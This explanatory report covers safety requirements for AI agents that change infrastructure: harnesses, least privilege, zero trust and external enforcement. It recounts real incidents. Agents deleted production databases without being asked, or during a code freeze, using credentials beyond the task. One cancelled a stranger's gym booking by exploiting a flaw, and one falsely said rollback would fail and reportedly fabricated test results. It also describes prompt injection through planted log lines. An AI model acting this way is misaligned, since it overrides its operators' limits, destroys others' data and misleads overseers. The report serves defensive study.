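# Safety requirements for AI agents that make lasting and irreversible changes to infrastructure

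## How changing infrastructure differs from answering questions in a chat

An infrastructure agent is an AI model with tools that can change running computer, cloud, network or industrial systems. The model is usually a large language model, the same kind of program that answers questions in ChatGPT or Claude. Other services depend on the systems it changes, which include servers (computers that respond to requests from other computers), databases that hold a firm's records, and network rules that allow or block traffic. Many companies rent much of this infrastructure from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). They change it by sending commands over the internet, and an agent can send the same commands.

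Companies have quickly given agents more access. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that a year earlier it would have rejected giving the model enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. Its engineers separate how likely a failure is from how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but each new permission increases the possible damage. Engineers call this possible damage the blast radius, meaning how many systems and people, and how much data, a wrong action can affect.

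### One request, from sentence to deleted database

Suppose an engineer at an online shop types "remove the old test database". The shop has a live system that customers depend on, called production, and a copy for testing, called staging. The engineer means a database in staging that nobody has touched since spring.

The engineer's sentence goes first to the harness, the software around the model that runs its commands, returns the results and determines when to ask for permission. Google Cloud's *What is an agent harness?* explains that the model needs one because it can only generate text on its own. The harness combines the sentence with standing instructions and a list of available tools, then passes them all to the model. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, distinguishes the harness from the environment (the files, databases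 and command lines the agent acts on) and from the platform, the commercial channel that delivers the agent to a customer. The same model can therefore run in a restrictive harness at one firm and a permissive one at another.

The model's first output is a tool call, which is structured text requesting a list of databases. The harness runs it and returns two names, orders-test and orders-test-2. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person. The engineer's instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open what to do, which object to act on or how far to go. Either name could refer to the old test database, and "remove" could mean delete, or disconnect and keep a copy. The engineer means orders-test-2. The other database is among the production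 systems because a colleague once connected it to the live refunds page and never renamed it. The model can ask or guess. Suppose it guesses and produces a command to delete orders-test.

The harness may now stop at an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or an authorised system permits it. That system can be an automated reviewer, a separate model or classifier that judges an action before it runs. If the shop has set up neither, or if the command is approved, the harness attaches a credential, a secret key or token that shows the cloud provider which account is calling and what that account may do. The provider receives the credential and the command but not the engineer's request, so it cannot check whether the command matches what the engineer wanted. If the shop had followed least privilege, giving each user or program only the permissions its current task needs, the credential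 would have worked only in staging and the deletion would have failed. An agent that runs with the engineer's own credential can delete whatever the engineer can.

The command then reaches the control plane, the shared interfaces through which people and programs create, change and delete servers, storage, traffic rules and permissions. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* contrasts it with the data plane, which does a service's daily work, such as reading and writing files. One short command can set off a lot of work. To launch a single virtual server, AWS has to find a physical machine with spare capacity, allocate network interfaces, prepare a storage volume, generate credentials and add security rules. The command to delete orders-test is just as short, and once the provider accepts it, orders-test disappears and customers can no longer get refunds.

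After deleting the wrong database, the model receives a success message and reports that it has removed the old test database, the same report it would have given after deleting the right one.

### What chat safety practices take for granted

Developers of chat assistants train them to refuse harmful requests, filter their output, evaluate them answer by answer, and rely on the user to read each answer before acting on it. These practices suit a model that only produces text. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 66 studies, notes that a standalone model usually has little authority to modify external systems, so many of its failures have no effect beyond the output unless a person or another program acts on it.

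Training a model to refuse harmful requests assumes that the harm is visible in the request and that a model that refuses in its text will also not carry out the action. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested the second assumption on six leading models of the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The models were given mock tools in six regulated fields, one of them infrastructure, which produced 17,420 results. Every model produced cases in which its text refused a harmful request while its tool calls carried it out. In one case, the model's text said it had to follow data protection protocols while its tool calls queried and exported the forbidden records. Adding an instruction to verify authorisation before any tool call still left 219 such cases. The scoring used the last message of each exchange, so some of these refusals may have come after the call, with the model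 fetching the data and then declining to pass it on. A refusal at that point can still keep the data from the user, but it can't undo a deletion.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. It measured the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call once the model had tools. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat, but roughly 150 of those 289, or 52 percent, led to an unsafe call. The lowest share was 10 percent, for Command R 7B, though that model seldom called tools, and every call it made on a harmful request was unsafe. A safety reminder in the system prompt cut the share for Gemma 3 27B from 25 to 3 percent but left Qwen3-14B at 39 percent. The models are mostly small and older, and the tool versions of the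 prompts named specific tools while the chat versions did not, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest current agents, but they do show that a model's refusal rate in chat is poor evidence of how safely it will use tools.

Both experiments used requests with a harmful purpose. A request like "Remove the old test database" is harder for refusal training to handle because it contains nothing to refuse. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a computer on harmless instructions, with no attacker involved. In its main example, a user wants an account with limited privileges on a machine that people reach through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The agent misreads a slight ambiguity in the request and turns on password login for the whole machine, leaving it more exposed to intruders.

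Jones and colleagues found such cases with an automated search that repeatedly makes small changes to an ordinary instruction and observes what the agent does. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, the search produced harm from up to 72.5 percent of its starting points in operating-system tasks. Because the search is designed to find failures, that figure doesn't show how often they happen in normal use. Jones and colleagues also left out simple mistakes, such as clicking Delete instead of Save, which anyone who runs a server has to count too. How much damage a command can do depends on which object it reaches and what relies on that object, however courteous the wording or good the intentions.

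Output filters work when the harm lies in the text and there is time to withhold it before it reaches anyone. Cartagena and Teixeira point out that a tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes. A delete command that is routine in staging can be disastrous in production, and a filter that checks only the command's text cannot tell the two cases apart. A check therefore has to run before execution and use information about the system, such as what the database is for. Cartagena and Teixeira also ran their tests with software that blocked forbidden calls. It stopped the calls, but the models attempted them at the same rate as they did without it.

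Chat evaluations grade individual answers, but an agent has to be evaluated by the state in which it leaves the system. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking, where the evaluator should check whether the reservation exists in the database. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in research, from grading answers to checking whether the system reached the intended final state. Grading each step separately can also miss harm that arises only from the sequence, because each action changes what the model sees next.

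The harness, the software surrounding the model, also complicates evaluation. Liu recounts an early demonstration in which GPT-3.5 solved 48.1 percent of a set of coding tasks in a single pass and 95.1 percent inside a loop that let it revise its work. If the harness can affect capability that much, a safety score for the model alone is weak evidence about the deployed agent, and Liu recommends evaluating the model and harness together.

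In a chat, the user acts as a safety check because the answer is useless until someone reads it. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes this point by comparing chatbots with agents, which people let take many actions before returning to them. An engineer who asks a chatbot how to delete a database gets a command, looks at the name in it, and may notice that it is the wrong database. With an agent, the engineer may first see the name in a report after the agent has deleted the database. Requiring approval lets the engineer check the command before it runs, but it interrupts the work, and Anthropic concedes that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

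### Persistent state, irreversible actions, compliance duties and zero trust

Four features of infrastructure account for most of what chat safety leaves uncovered.

Persistent state is the data, settings, credentials or agent memory that remain after a session ends and affect what happens later. For example, an agent diagnosing a fault might open a network port to run a test, fix the fault and stop without closing the port. With nobody left in the conversation, an intruder may be the next person to find it. An agent might also save a wrong note to its memory about which database is safe to delete, and a later session can act on that note.

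An action is irreversible if the operator cannot undo its important effects within an acceptable time and cost. This depends on the circumstances as well as the command. If the shop has a copy of orders-test from five minutes ago, it can perform a rollback, returning the system to an earlier recorded state, and lose very little. If the latest copy is a week old, the shop loses a week of refund records. With no copy, it loses every record in the database. After an agent deleted the production data of the software company PocketOS, the company restored from a backup about three months old. Backups cannot undo some effects, such as an email sent to ten thousand customers. The firm can then only take a compensating action, which is a new action, such as a correction or a refund, that offsets the effects of the earlier one.

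Compliance duties come from outside the firm, from laws, regulators, auditors and contracts. Many organisations must run change control, a recorded process for proposing, approving, testing and reviewing changes to their systems. Many must also keep separation of duties, which means that no single person or program may both make and approve a sensitive change. Suppose an agent at a bank writes a change to the payments system and then approves it with an engineer's credential. Even if the change is flawless, the record names an engineer who never looked at it, and the bank cannot show an auditor that anyone did. A chat answer about the same system would have needed no such approval record until somebody acted on it.

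Zero trust is a security model that checks every request individually and trusts none because of its origin or an earlier approval. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Zero Trust Architecture* compares older networks to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted to move freely among the gates. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. If an engineer lets an agent read a server's error log in the morning, that permission doesn't count as a reason to let the agent restart the server in the afternoon.

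This security model also suits agents because attackers can redirect their behaviour by hiding instructions in material the agents read, which is called prompt injection. An attacker might plant a line in that error log telling the agent to copy the customer database elsewhere. The agent's request to copy it would still carry a valid credential and come from inside the company network, so neither fact is a reason to trust the request.

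Rose and colleagues define zero trust through decisions on each request, yet one of their tenets grants access for each session. This leaves some room for an agent, which can make hundreds of requests in a session, to act without a check on each one. Zero trust also checks only whether a caller has permission to act. An agent with permission to delete the orders-test database passes every check, even if the engineer meant a different database.

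### The gym waiting list

A small Australian case from August 2026 shows these features outside a data centre. A man called Andrew in the reports, who works for a company that sells AI products, was trying out OpenClaw, a free agent program, with Claude as its model. According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, which follows ABC News's original report, he wanted a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes well beyond the permitted period. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether it was possible to move him to the top.

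A chatbot would have answered that question, but the agent tried it out on a real reservation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the agent's report that the booking interface had no authorisation checks on cancelling other people's reservations, and that it had tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person first in the queue. Andrew was now third. Alarmed, he asked the agent to undo the change, and it replied that it could not add the person back. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* adds that the stranger would have had to rejoin at the end of the queue, and that the agent conceded it should have tested the move before making it.

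The story is based on Andrew's account and his agent's messages. The software company told ABC News that it did not discuss specific security matters. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) responded to the report with advice the next day. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system meets the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent. ASD advised individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to have a person review and approve their actions.

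By that standard Andrew had done little wrong, since booking a gym class is a very low-risk errand. The risk came from the booking system, which did not enforce the limits that members saw on the website. The agent could delete the lost place, which was persistent state in somebody else's database, but could not restore it. Responsibility is also unclear. IBTimes UK notes that the relevant Australian computer offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised, and Andrew had only asked a question. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) found that in dozens of breaches, people likewise set the objective and agents improvised the means.

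Andrew was a private customer using free software for a personal errand, so what matters for safety is whether a system makes lasting changes outside itself, not whether it is a consumer or business product. A bank's internal assistant that only looks up the staff handbook is a business product, but the practices built for chat cover most of what can go wrong with it. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) made the same distinction. It asked for evidence about systems whose actions cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself" and left out chatbots that do not act autonomously.

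### Four positions on making agents safe

People who build, secure and regulate infrastructure agents broadly agree that safety measures designed for chat are insufficient, but they hold four different positions on what else is needed.

- Enforce limits outside the model, so that permissions and fixed rules in the surrounding systems stop a forbidden action whatever the model produces.
- Confine agents to low-risk work, as guidance from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies advises, so that a mistake cannot reach anything vital.
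- Make changes reversible, with copies, delays and rehearsals that let an operator recover from a wrong action after it has run.
- Rely on trained judgement with automated review, so that the model itself pauses when it is unsure and a reviewer examines risky commands before they run.

An operator can adopt all of these at once, and many will. The dispute is over which one to rely on when the others fail. For the online shop, the options are a credential that works only in staging, a rule that keeps agents away from databases, a recent backup, or a model that asks which database the engineer meant.

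## What happened when agents destroyed production data

The shop with two test databases is hypothetical, but agents deleted live databases at three real businesses between July 2025 and April 2026. All three owners eventually got their data back, though each had reason to think for a time that it was gone.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, described the events on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

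The agent ran into a login credential in staging that did not match the one the system expected. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage in which PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, keeps a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a credential to carry out the deletion and found a token for Railway's interface in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's interface, including deleting volumes.

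The agent then sent Railway one request, which identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Railway checked that the token was valid, then deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's *Backups* documentation listed daily, weekly and monthly schedules, but Crane quotes another line of the documentation which says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer could have turned on all three schedules and still lost all of those backups when the volume was wiped.

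PocketOS had written rules for the agent. Cursor's standing instructions included warnings against destructive commands, and Crane had added safety rules for the project. These rules were text in the model's prompt and were never sent to Railway's servers.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access, so each one amounted to full control of the account. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that tokens could be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. The ordinary tokens he lists limit where they can be used but not what they can do there,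 so his response does not resolve Crane's complaint that a token for managing web addresses could also delete a database.

Neither man explains how a fault in staging led the agent to delete a production volume. The agent said afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

### What Railway recovered

The first reports described a permanent loss. Crane wrote that PocketOS restored its systems from a three-month-old backup, which lacked every later reservation and new customer account. That Saturday, staff at rental counters had no record of the people who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of data were gone.

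The old backup was needed only until Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes a later post by Crane, dated 27 April, saying that Railway has recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. According to Leib's ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both say the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in touch. By then, about two days had passed since the deletion. Crane had contacted lawyers and publicly urged Railway's customers to reconsider using it, so his agreement on this point is stronger evidence than Railway's own account. The lasting harm was a weekend of business without current records and the work of reconstructing them.

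The recovered data came from what Railway calls disaster backups, copies that it stores at another site in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. Railway keeps them whether or not a customer sets up backups. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told Crane whether such a recovery was possible. Abdelwahab says the agent's request went through an older interface that deleted at once and made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's web dashboard would have delayed the same deletion by 48 hours and offered a button to undo it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older interface and now also delays the deletion of backups.

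The outcome might have been worse if a command inside the database had erased the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's forum, the operator of a database for a children's science education franchise asked for the same help after such a command erased its contents. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because Railway's snapshot guarded against the deletion of a whole volume through Railway's own interface.

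### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform where people describe an application in plain language and an agent builds and runs it. He was making an app for SaaStr, his community for software businesses. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. By SaaStr's count, the database held 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles.

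The freeze existed only as instructions in the conversation. Lemkin's team gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could reach live records because Replit used the same database for development and the published app, which the team had not realised.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the published app has its own database.

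### DataTalks.Club and the Terraform state file

In the third case, a person watched the agent work and agreed to the command that did the damage. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, an online community with free data engineering courses. He managed its course platform with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that he also teaches.

An engineer who uses Terraform writes text files describing the servers, networks and databases they want, and Terraform issues the cloud commands that create them. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform needs a record, called a state file, to match each item in the description to a real object in the cloud account. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform stores this file locally by default, but the company recommends shared storage.

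If the state file is missing, Terraform treats everything in the description as not yet built and plans to create all of it. The command "terraform destroy" deletes the objects that the state file lists. It can remove a few duplicates or an entire platform, depending on the contents of that file, which the command does not name.

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, says the deletion happened on the night of 26 February 2026. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a second website to an existing Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the new project separate, but he decided against it to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

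He had also changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that Terraform planned to create about a hundred new objects when he expected five or six. He had switched off the harness's permission prompts, so Claude was already creating them while he read the plan. He stopped it and told it to delete only the new duplicates, leave production alone, and show him a list first.

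While Claude was deleting duplicates, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder from the other computer and pointed Claude to it. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the production state file replaced the nearly empty one without Grigorev noticing. Claude then proposed "terraform destroy" as a simpler way to finish the job, and Grigorev agreed, believing that the state still listed only duplicates. The command removed the database, the private network, the load balancers and the servers.

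Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. That mistake explains the duplicates, which came from the missing state file, but not the deletion, which happened because the correct state file arrived at the wrong moment.

AWS had deleted the nightly backups together with the database. Grigorev paid for a higher tier of support, which added about 10 percent to his bill. Within about 90 minutes of the deletion, AWS staff had found a copy that he could not see in his account. They restored it after 24 hours, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He has since turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform does not control. A nightly job also builds a database from the latest backup and queries it to check that the backup works. He now runs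 Terraform commands for this setup himself.

| | PocketOS | Replit | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Routine task in staging; no request to delete | Make no changes during the freeze | Delete duplicates only; later, consent to "terraform destroy" |
| Permission | Token with access to the whole Railway account | Direct access to the live database | Control of production, with permission prompts off |
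| Missing barrier | Narrow token; delay or confirmation on the older interface | Separate databases; a freeze that the platform enforced | Separate state for each project; deletion protection |
| Loss at the time | Production database and visible backups | Records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Course platform, its database and visible backups |
| Recovery | All data, according to Railway, after about two days | Data recovered, though the agent had said rollback would fail | Database restored after 24 hours |
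| Later change | 48-hour delay on deletions through the interface | Separate databases, planning mode, better rollback | Independent backups, deletion protection, commands run by hand |

All three owners recovered their data using methods they either had not known about or had heard would not work. At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the provider held a copy that the agent could not reach because the customer's credentials did not give access to it.

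### Amazon's dispute over the Kiro outage

A fourth case is less certain because Amazon rejects the press account of it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system in mid-December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of that report, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's summary adds that Amazon's AI tools had the permissions of a human operator, and that AWS made peer review of such changes mandatory only afterwards. The Financial Times counted at least two such outages.

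In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributes the event to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It says the disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the disruption. Amazon also says its storage and database services kept working, so the case is an outage rather than a data loss.

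The two versions conflict less than the headlines suggest, because an agent's output determines which of the actions permitted by a badly configured role actually happen. Amazon fairly points out that a person with the same role could have caused the same outage, but this does not show that a person would have chosen to delete the environment. GeekWire wrote that the dispute raised the wider question of who is responsible when an agent's action goes wrong. Because the accounts come from anonymous sources and the tool's maker, the case supports little beyond the claim that broad permissions were involved, which both sides accept.

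### A human deletion: GitLab in 2017

People deleted production databases long before agents did. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, published a detailed account of how one of its engineers did so. Late on 31 January 2017, he was trying to repair a standby copy of the main database that had fallen behind. The repair required him to empty the standby's data directory, but he ran the delete command on the main server by mistake. He stopped it within a second or two, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained.

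GitLab then found that its regular backups had been failing for some time. The backup program was the wrong version for the database, and the emails that should have warned the staff never reached them. The company recovered from a copy that an engineer happened to have made by hand six hours earlier. It permanently lost the database changes made after that copy, which affected roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Measured by permanent data loss, the human error did more damage than any of the three agents.

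The missing barriers look similar to those in other incidents. Nothing stopped a destructive command from running on the wrong machine, and nobody had tested the backups. The closest match is the DataTalks.Club incident, in which the command would have been correct against a different target.

Abdelwahab argues that people and agents fail differently. He writes that a person knows production and staging are different, and stops and asks for help after noticing a mistake, whereas an agent tends to carry on. GitLab's engineer did stop when he noticed his mistake, but knowing that his two servers were different had not prevented it, because he was wrong about which one he was typing into.

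GitLab's engineer was assigned to delete a directory and had the authority to do it, but the PocketOS agent was working on a different task. It chose deletion to get around an obstacle and used a credential that its owner had issued for another purpose. A human colleague who did that would be asked whether they had acted improperly, as well as whether they had been careless.

### The agent's written confession

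Much of the attention to Crane's post went to what he called the agent's confession. When he asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presented the reply as the agent "on the record, in writing".

A language model produces such a reply as it does any other text, by continuing the conversation. The conversation already contained the rules, the commands and a question from an owner who had just lost his database, which was enough material for a convincing apology. The model does not need access to the process that caused the deletion, and it might well have written much the same apology if the cause had been different. Developers also train assistants to be agreeable, which makes them likely to accept blame when accused.

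The PocketOS reply contains a sign of this. In it, the agent cited a rule from its standing instructions that forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. A deletion request to a hosting provider is not a git command, but the agent extended the rule to cover it, reasoning that deleting a database is far worse, and listed it as a violation. The extension is sensible, but nothing in the reply shows that the rule affected the agent's behaviour before the deletion.

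Replit's agent gave an even more human explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, it said that it "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the catastrophe at 95 out of 100. The same agent had wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would fail, and AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry adds that it reportedly fabricated test results. An investigator who has rejected its account of the backups has no good reason to believe its account of its own motives. Lemkin told Nolan that he should have challenged the agent's claims about the deletion and would do so now.

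An agent's confession can still give an investigator facts to check, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request. The investigator can check that in the harness's log of commands, without the agent's help. The best-established fact about PocketOS is the deletion request itself, which both Crane and Railway have published.

### How far incident reports can be trusted

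These cases show that a chain of ordinary failures can lead an agent from a minor task to deleting a production database. In the PocketOS case, the agent used a leading model of the time and had written safety rules, which is evidence against the claim that a better model or a firmer prompt rules out such an accident.

The reports cannot show how often agents destroy production data, because they describe single accidents and don't give the total number of changes that agents made to production systems over the same months. Publicity also affects which accidents become known. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, while a firm that restores a table in ten minutes has little to report, and a firm that fears for its reputation may keep quiet about a much larger loss. The published cases could be nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction of them.

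Some accounts of the PocketOS deletion contain errors. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, records significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The lost data was later recovered, and 30 hours is the period covered by Crane's post. By the end of that period, his customers were operating again with gaps in their data. A researcher who ranked incidents by severity from the OECD entry alone would therefore rank PocketOS too high. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry does mention the recovery. Leib's report describes Cursor as Railway's product, but a separate company makes it.

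Most of the sources also have something at stake. Crane had called in lawyers, Abdelwahab's post promotes Railway's own tools for agents, and Amazon sells Kiro. Grigorev is unusual in blaming himself, which makes his account of his own mistakes easier to believe, although he also says he does not want to give up a tool that saves him so much time.

Comparing the PocketOS and GitLab incidents cannot show whether agents do worse than people. That would require counting wrong deletions per thousand changes for people and agents with the same tasks, permissions and time pressure.

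## The case for enforcing limits outside the model

At PocketOS and Replit, agents did what their owners had told them not to do. This does not surprise people who want limits enforced outside the model, because an instruction in a prompt only makes an action less likely. If the agent's credential lacks the necessary permission, the action fails regardless of what the model produced or why.

An instruction takes effect only if the model follows it, and the model receives its operator's rules, the engineer's request and the contents of an error log as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. Anyone who can write to the log can therefore add text to the same stream as the operator's rules.

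Better training lowers the rate of bad commands, but agents issue a lot of commands. Suppose one command in 10,000 is ruinous and the errors are independent. An agent that issues 10,000 commands a month has a 63 percent chance of issuing at least one ruinous command in that time (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The rate is invented, but at any fixed rate above zero, a ruinous command becomes almost certain if the agent runs for long enough.

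*aiAuthZ* (2026) compares models' own refusals with limits enforced outside the model. It tested 15 language models in eight attack scenarios. The models refused between 38 and 100 percent of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half. The paper then tested a gateway placed between the models and their tools. The gateway verifies a signature on each user message to identify the sender, and checks the tool, the file path, the recipient and the size of any write against fixed rules. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model, and each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds. The test was small, with eight scenarios from a single collection, and fixed rules work best against attacks that their author could study beforehand. Still, the result shows that an external limit can hold equally well whether a model refuses all attacks or only some of them.

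### Separating the decision from its enforcement

Rose and colleagues divide access control between a policy decision point, which determines whether a caller may have access, and a policy enforcement point, which sits in front of the resource and admits or blocks the caller. The decision point has two parts. A policy engine evaluates the request using the organisation's rules and current information about the caller and the resource. A policy administrator then issues a credential for the session and signals the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

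Two of their network requirements apply to agents. Callers should be able to reach a protected resource only through an enforcement point. The components that decide on access should also communicate over a separate network that ordinary machines cannot reach, so that a program asking for access cannot edit the rules. A harness that asks the engineer for permission and then runs the command itself meets neither requirement. The owner of DataTalks.Club could turn off the harness's permission prompts with a setting.

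Under the tenets of zero trust, an operator can grant access for a whole session but require fresh authorisation partway through, for example when the caller requests a new resource, modifies one or behaves unusually. Deleting a database modifies a resource, so the operator can let an agent read logs for an hour on one approval and still require a new decision before it deletes anything.

### What an agent needs under zero trust

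An agent first needs its own identity. If it borrows an engineer's credential, the enforcement point cannot tell the two apart, so it cannot apply a stricter rule to the agent. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform for running agents that gives each agent a cryptographic certificate when it starts. The agent presents the certificate when it opens a connection, and the platform passes the identity on to every service that handles the request.

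Standards for agent identity and authorisation are unsettled. In the draft NIST paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, and how to tie it to the person who authorised the work. Their candidate standards include OAuth, which issues tokens that let one program act for a user, and SPIFFE, which issues identities to running programs. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft drew more than 600 formal responses.

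Authenticating an agent establishes only who is making the request. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, notes that a legitimate, correctly authenticated agent can still act outside its task after hostile text has hijacked it. The agent's credential should therefore be short-lived and cover one task. For the task "remove the old test database", the credential might allow the agent to delete one named database in staging and expire after ten minutes.

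*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies already use systems that issue temporary credentials on approval, and that cloud providers cap what a program's account may do. Neither method bases permissions on the content of the task. The paper proposes doing so in a trusted service outside the agent, since a hijacked agent could otherwise request whatever permissions the attacker needed. Agyn also keeps secrets from the model by giving them only to the separate container (an isolated software environment) that runs the tool.

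If agent A delegates parts of a job to agents B and C, and an attacker then takes over A, the credentials of B and C may remain valid. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) proposes tracking the whole chain of delegation so that, when one agent has a problem, the system can restrict the others to a smaller set of permissions before their credentials expire.

An agent can use even a narrow credential at the wrong time, so the policy engine should also compare each action with the current state of the system. Rose and colleagues recommend that it take a caller's recent history into account where possible. In their example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and requests for more than 100 raise an alert. For an infrastructure agent, useful facts would include which services depend on a server, how busy it is, and whether a person has just changed it.

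Staging and production should sit on separate network segments behind separate gateways, which Rose and colleagues call micro-segmentation. The two environments should also use separate accounts, so that a staging credential does not work in production.

The last requirement is a log that the agent cannot alter. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs agents at the lowest of three hardware privilege levels and checks their actions from the level above, so a compromised agent cannot change the checker's memory. Omega records each action in a tamper-evident log, with the agent's identity, the input and the policy applied. A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to include in each record a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous record. If someone changes an old record, it no longer matches the hash in the next one.

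### The confused deputy

An agent needs narrow permissions even if it never disobeys. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes how a compiler destroyed the billing records of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

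The compiler was a deputy because it acted for others. It was confused because it held authority from both the user and the company and could not indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Users without access to the billing file have no capability for it, so they cannot pass one to the compiler.

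An agent that reads an error log while holding an engineer's credential is in the same position as the compiler. Someone who plants a line in the log has no right to access the customer database, but the agent does. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no privilege to perform.

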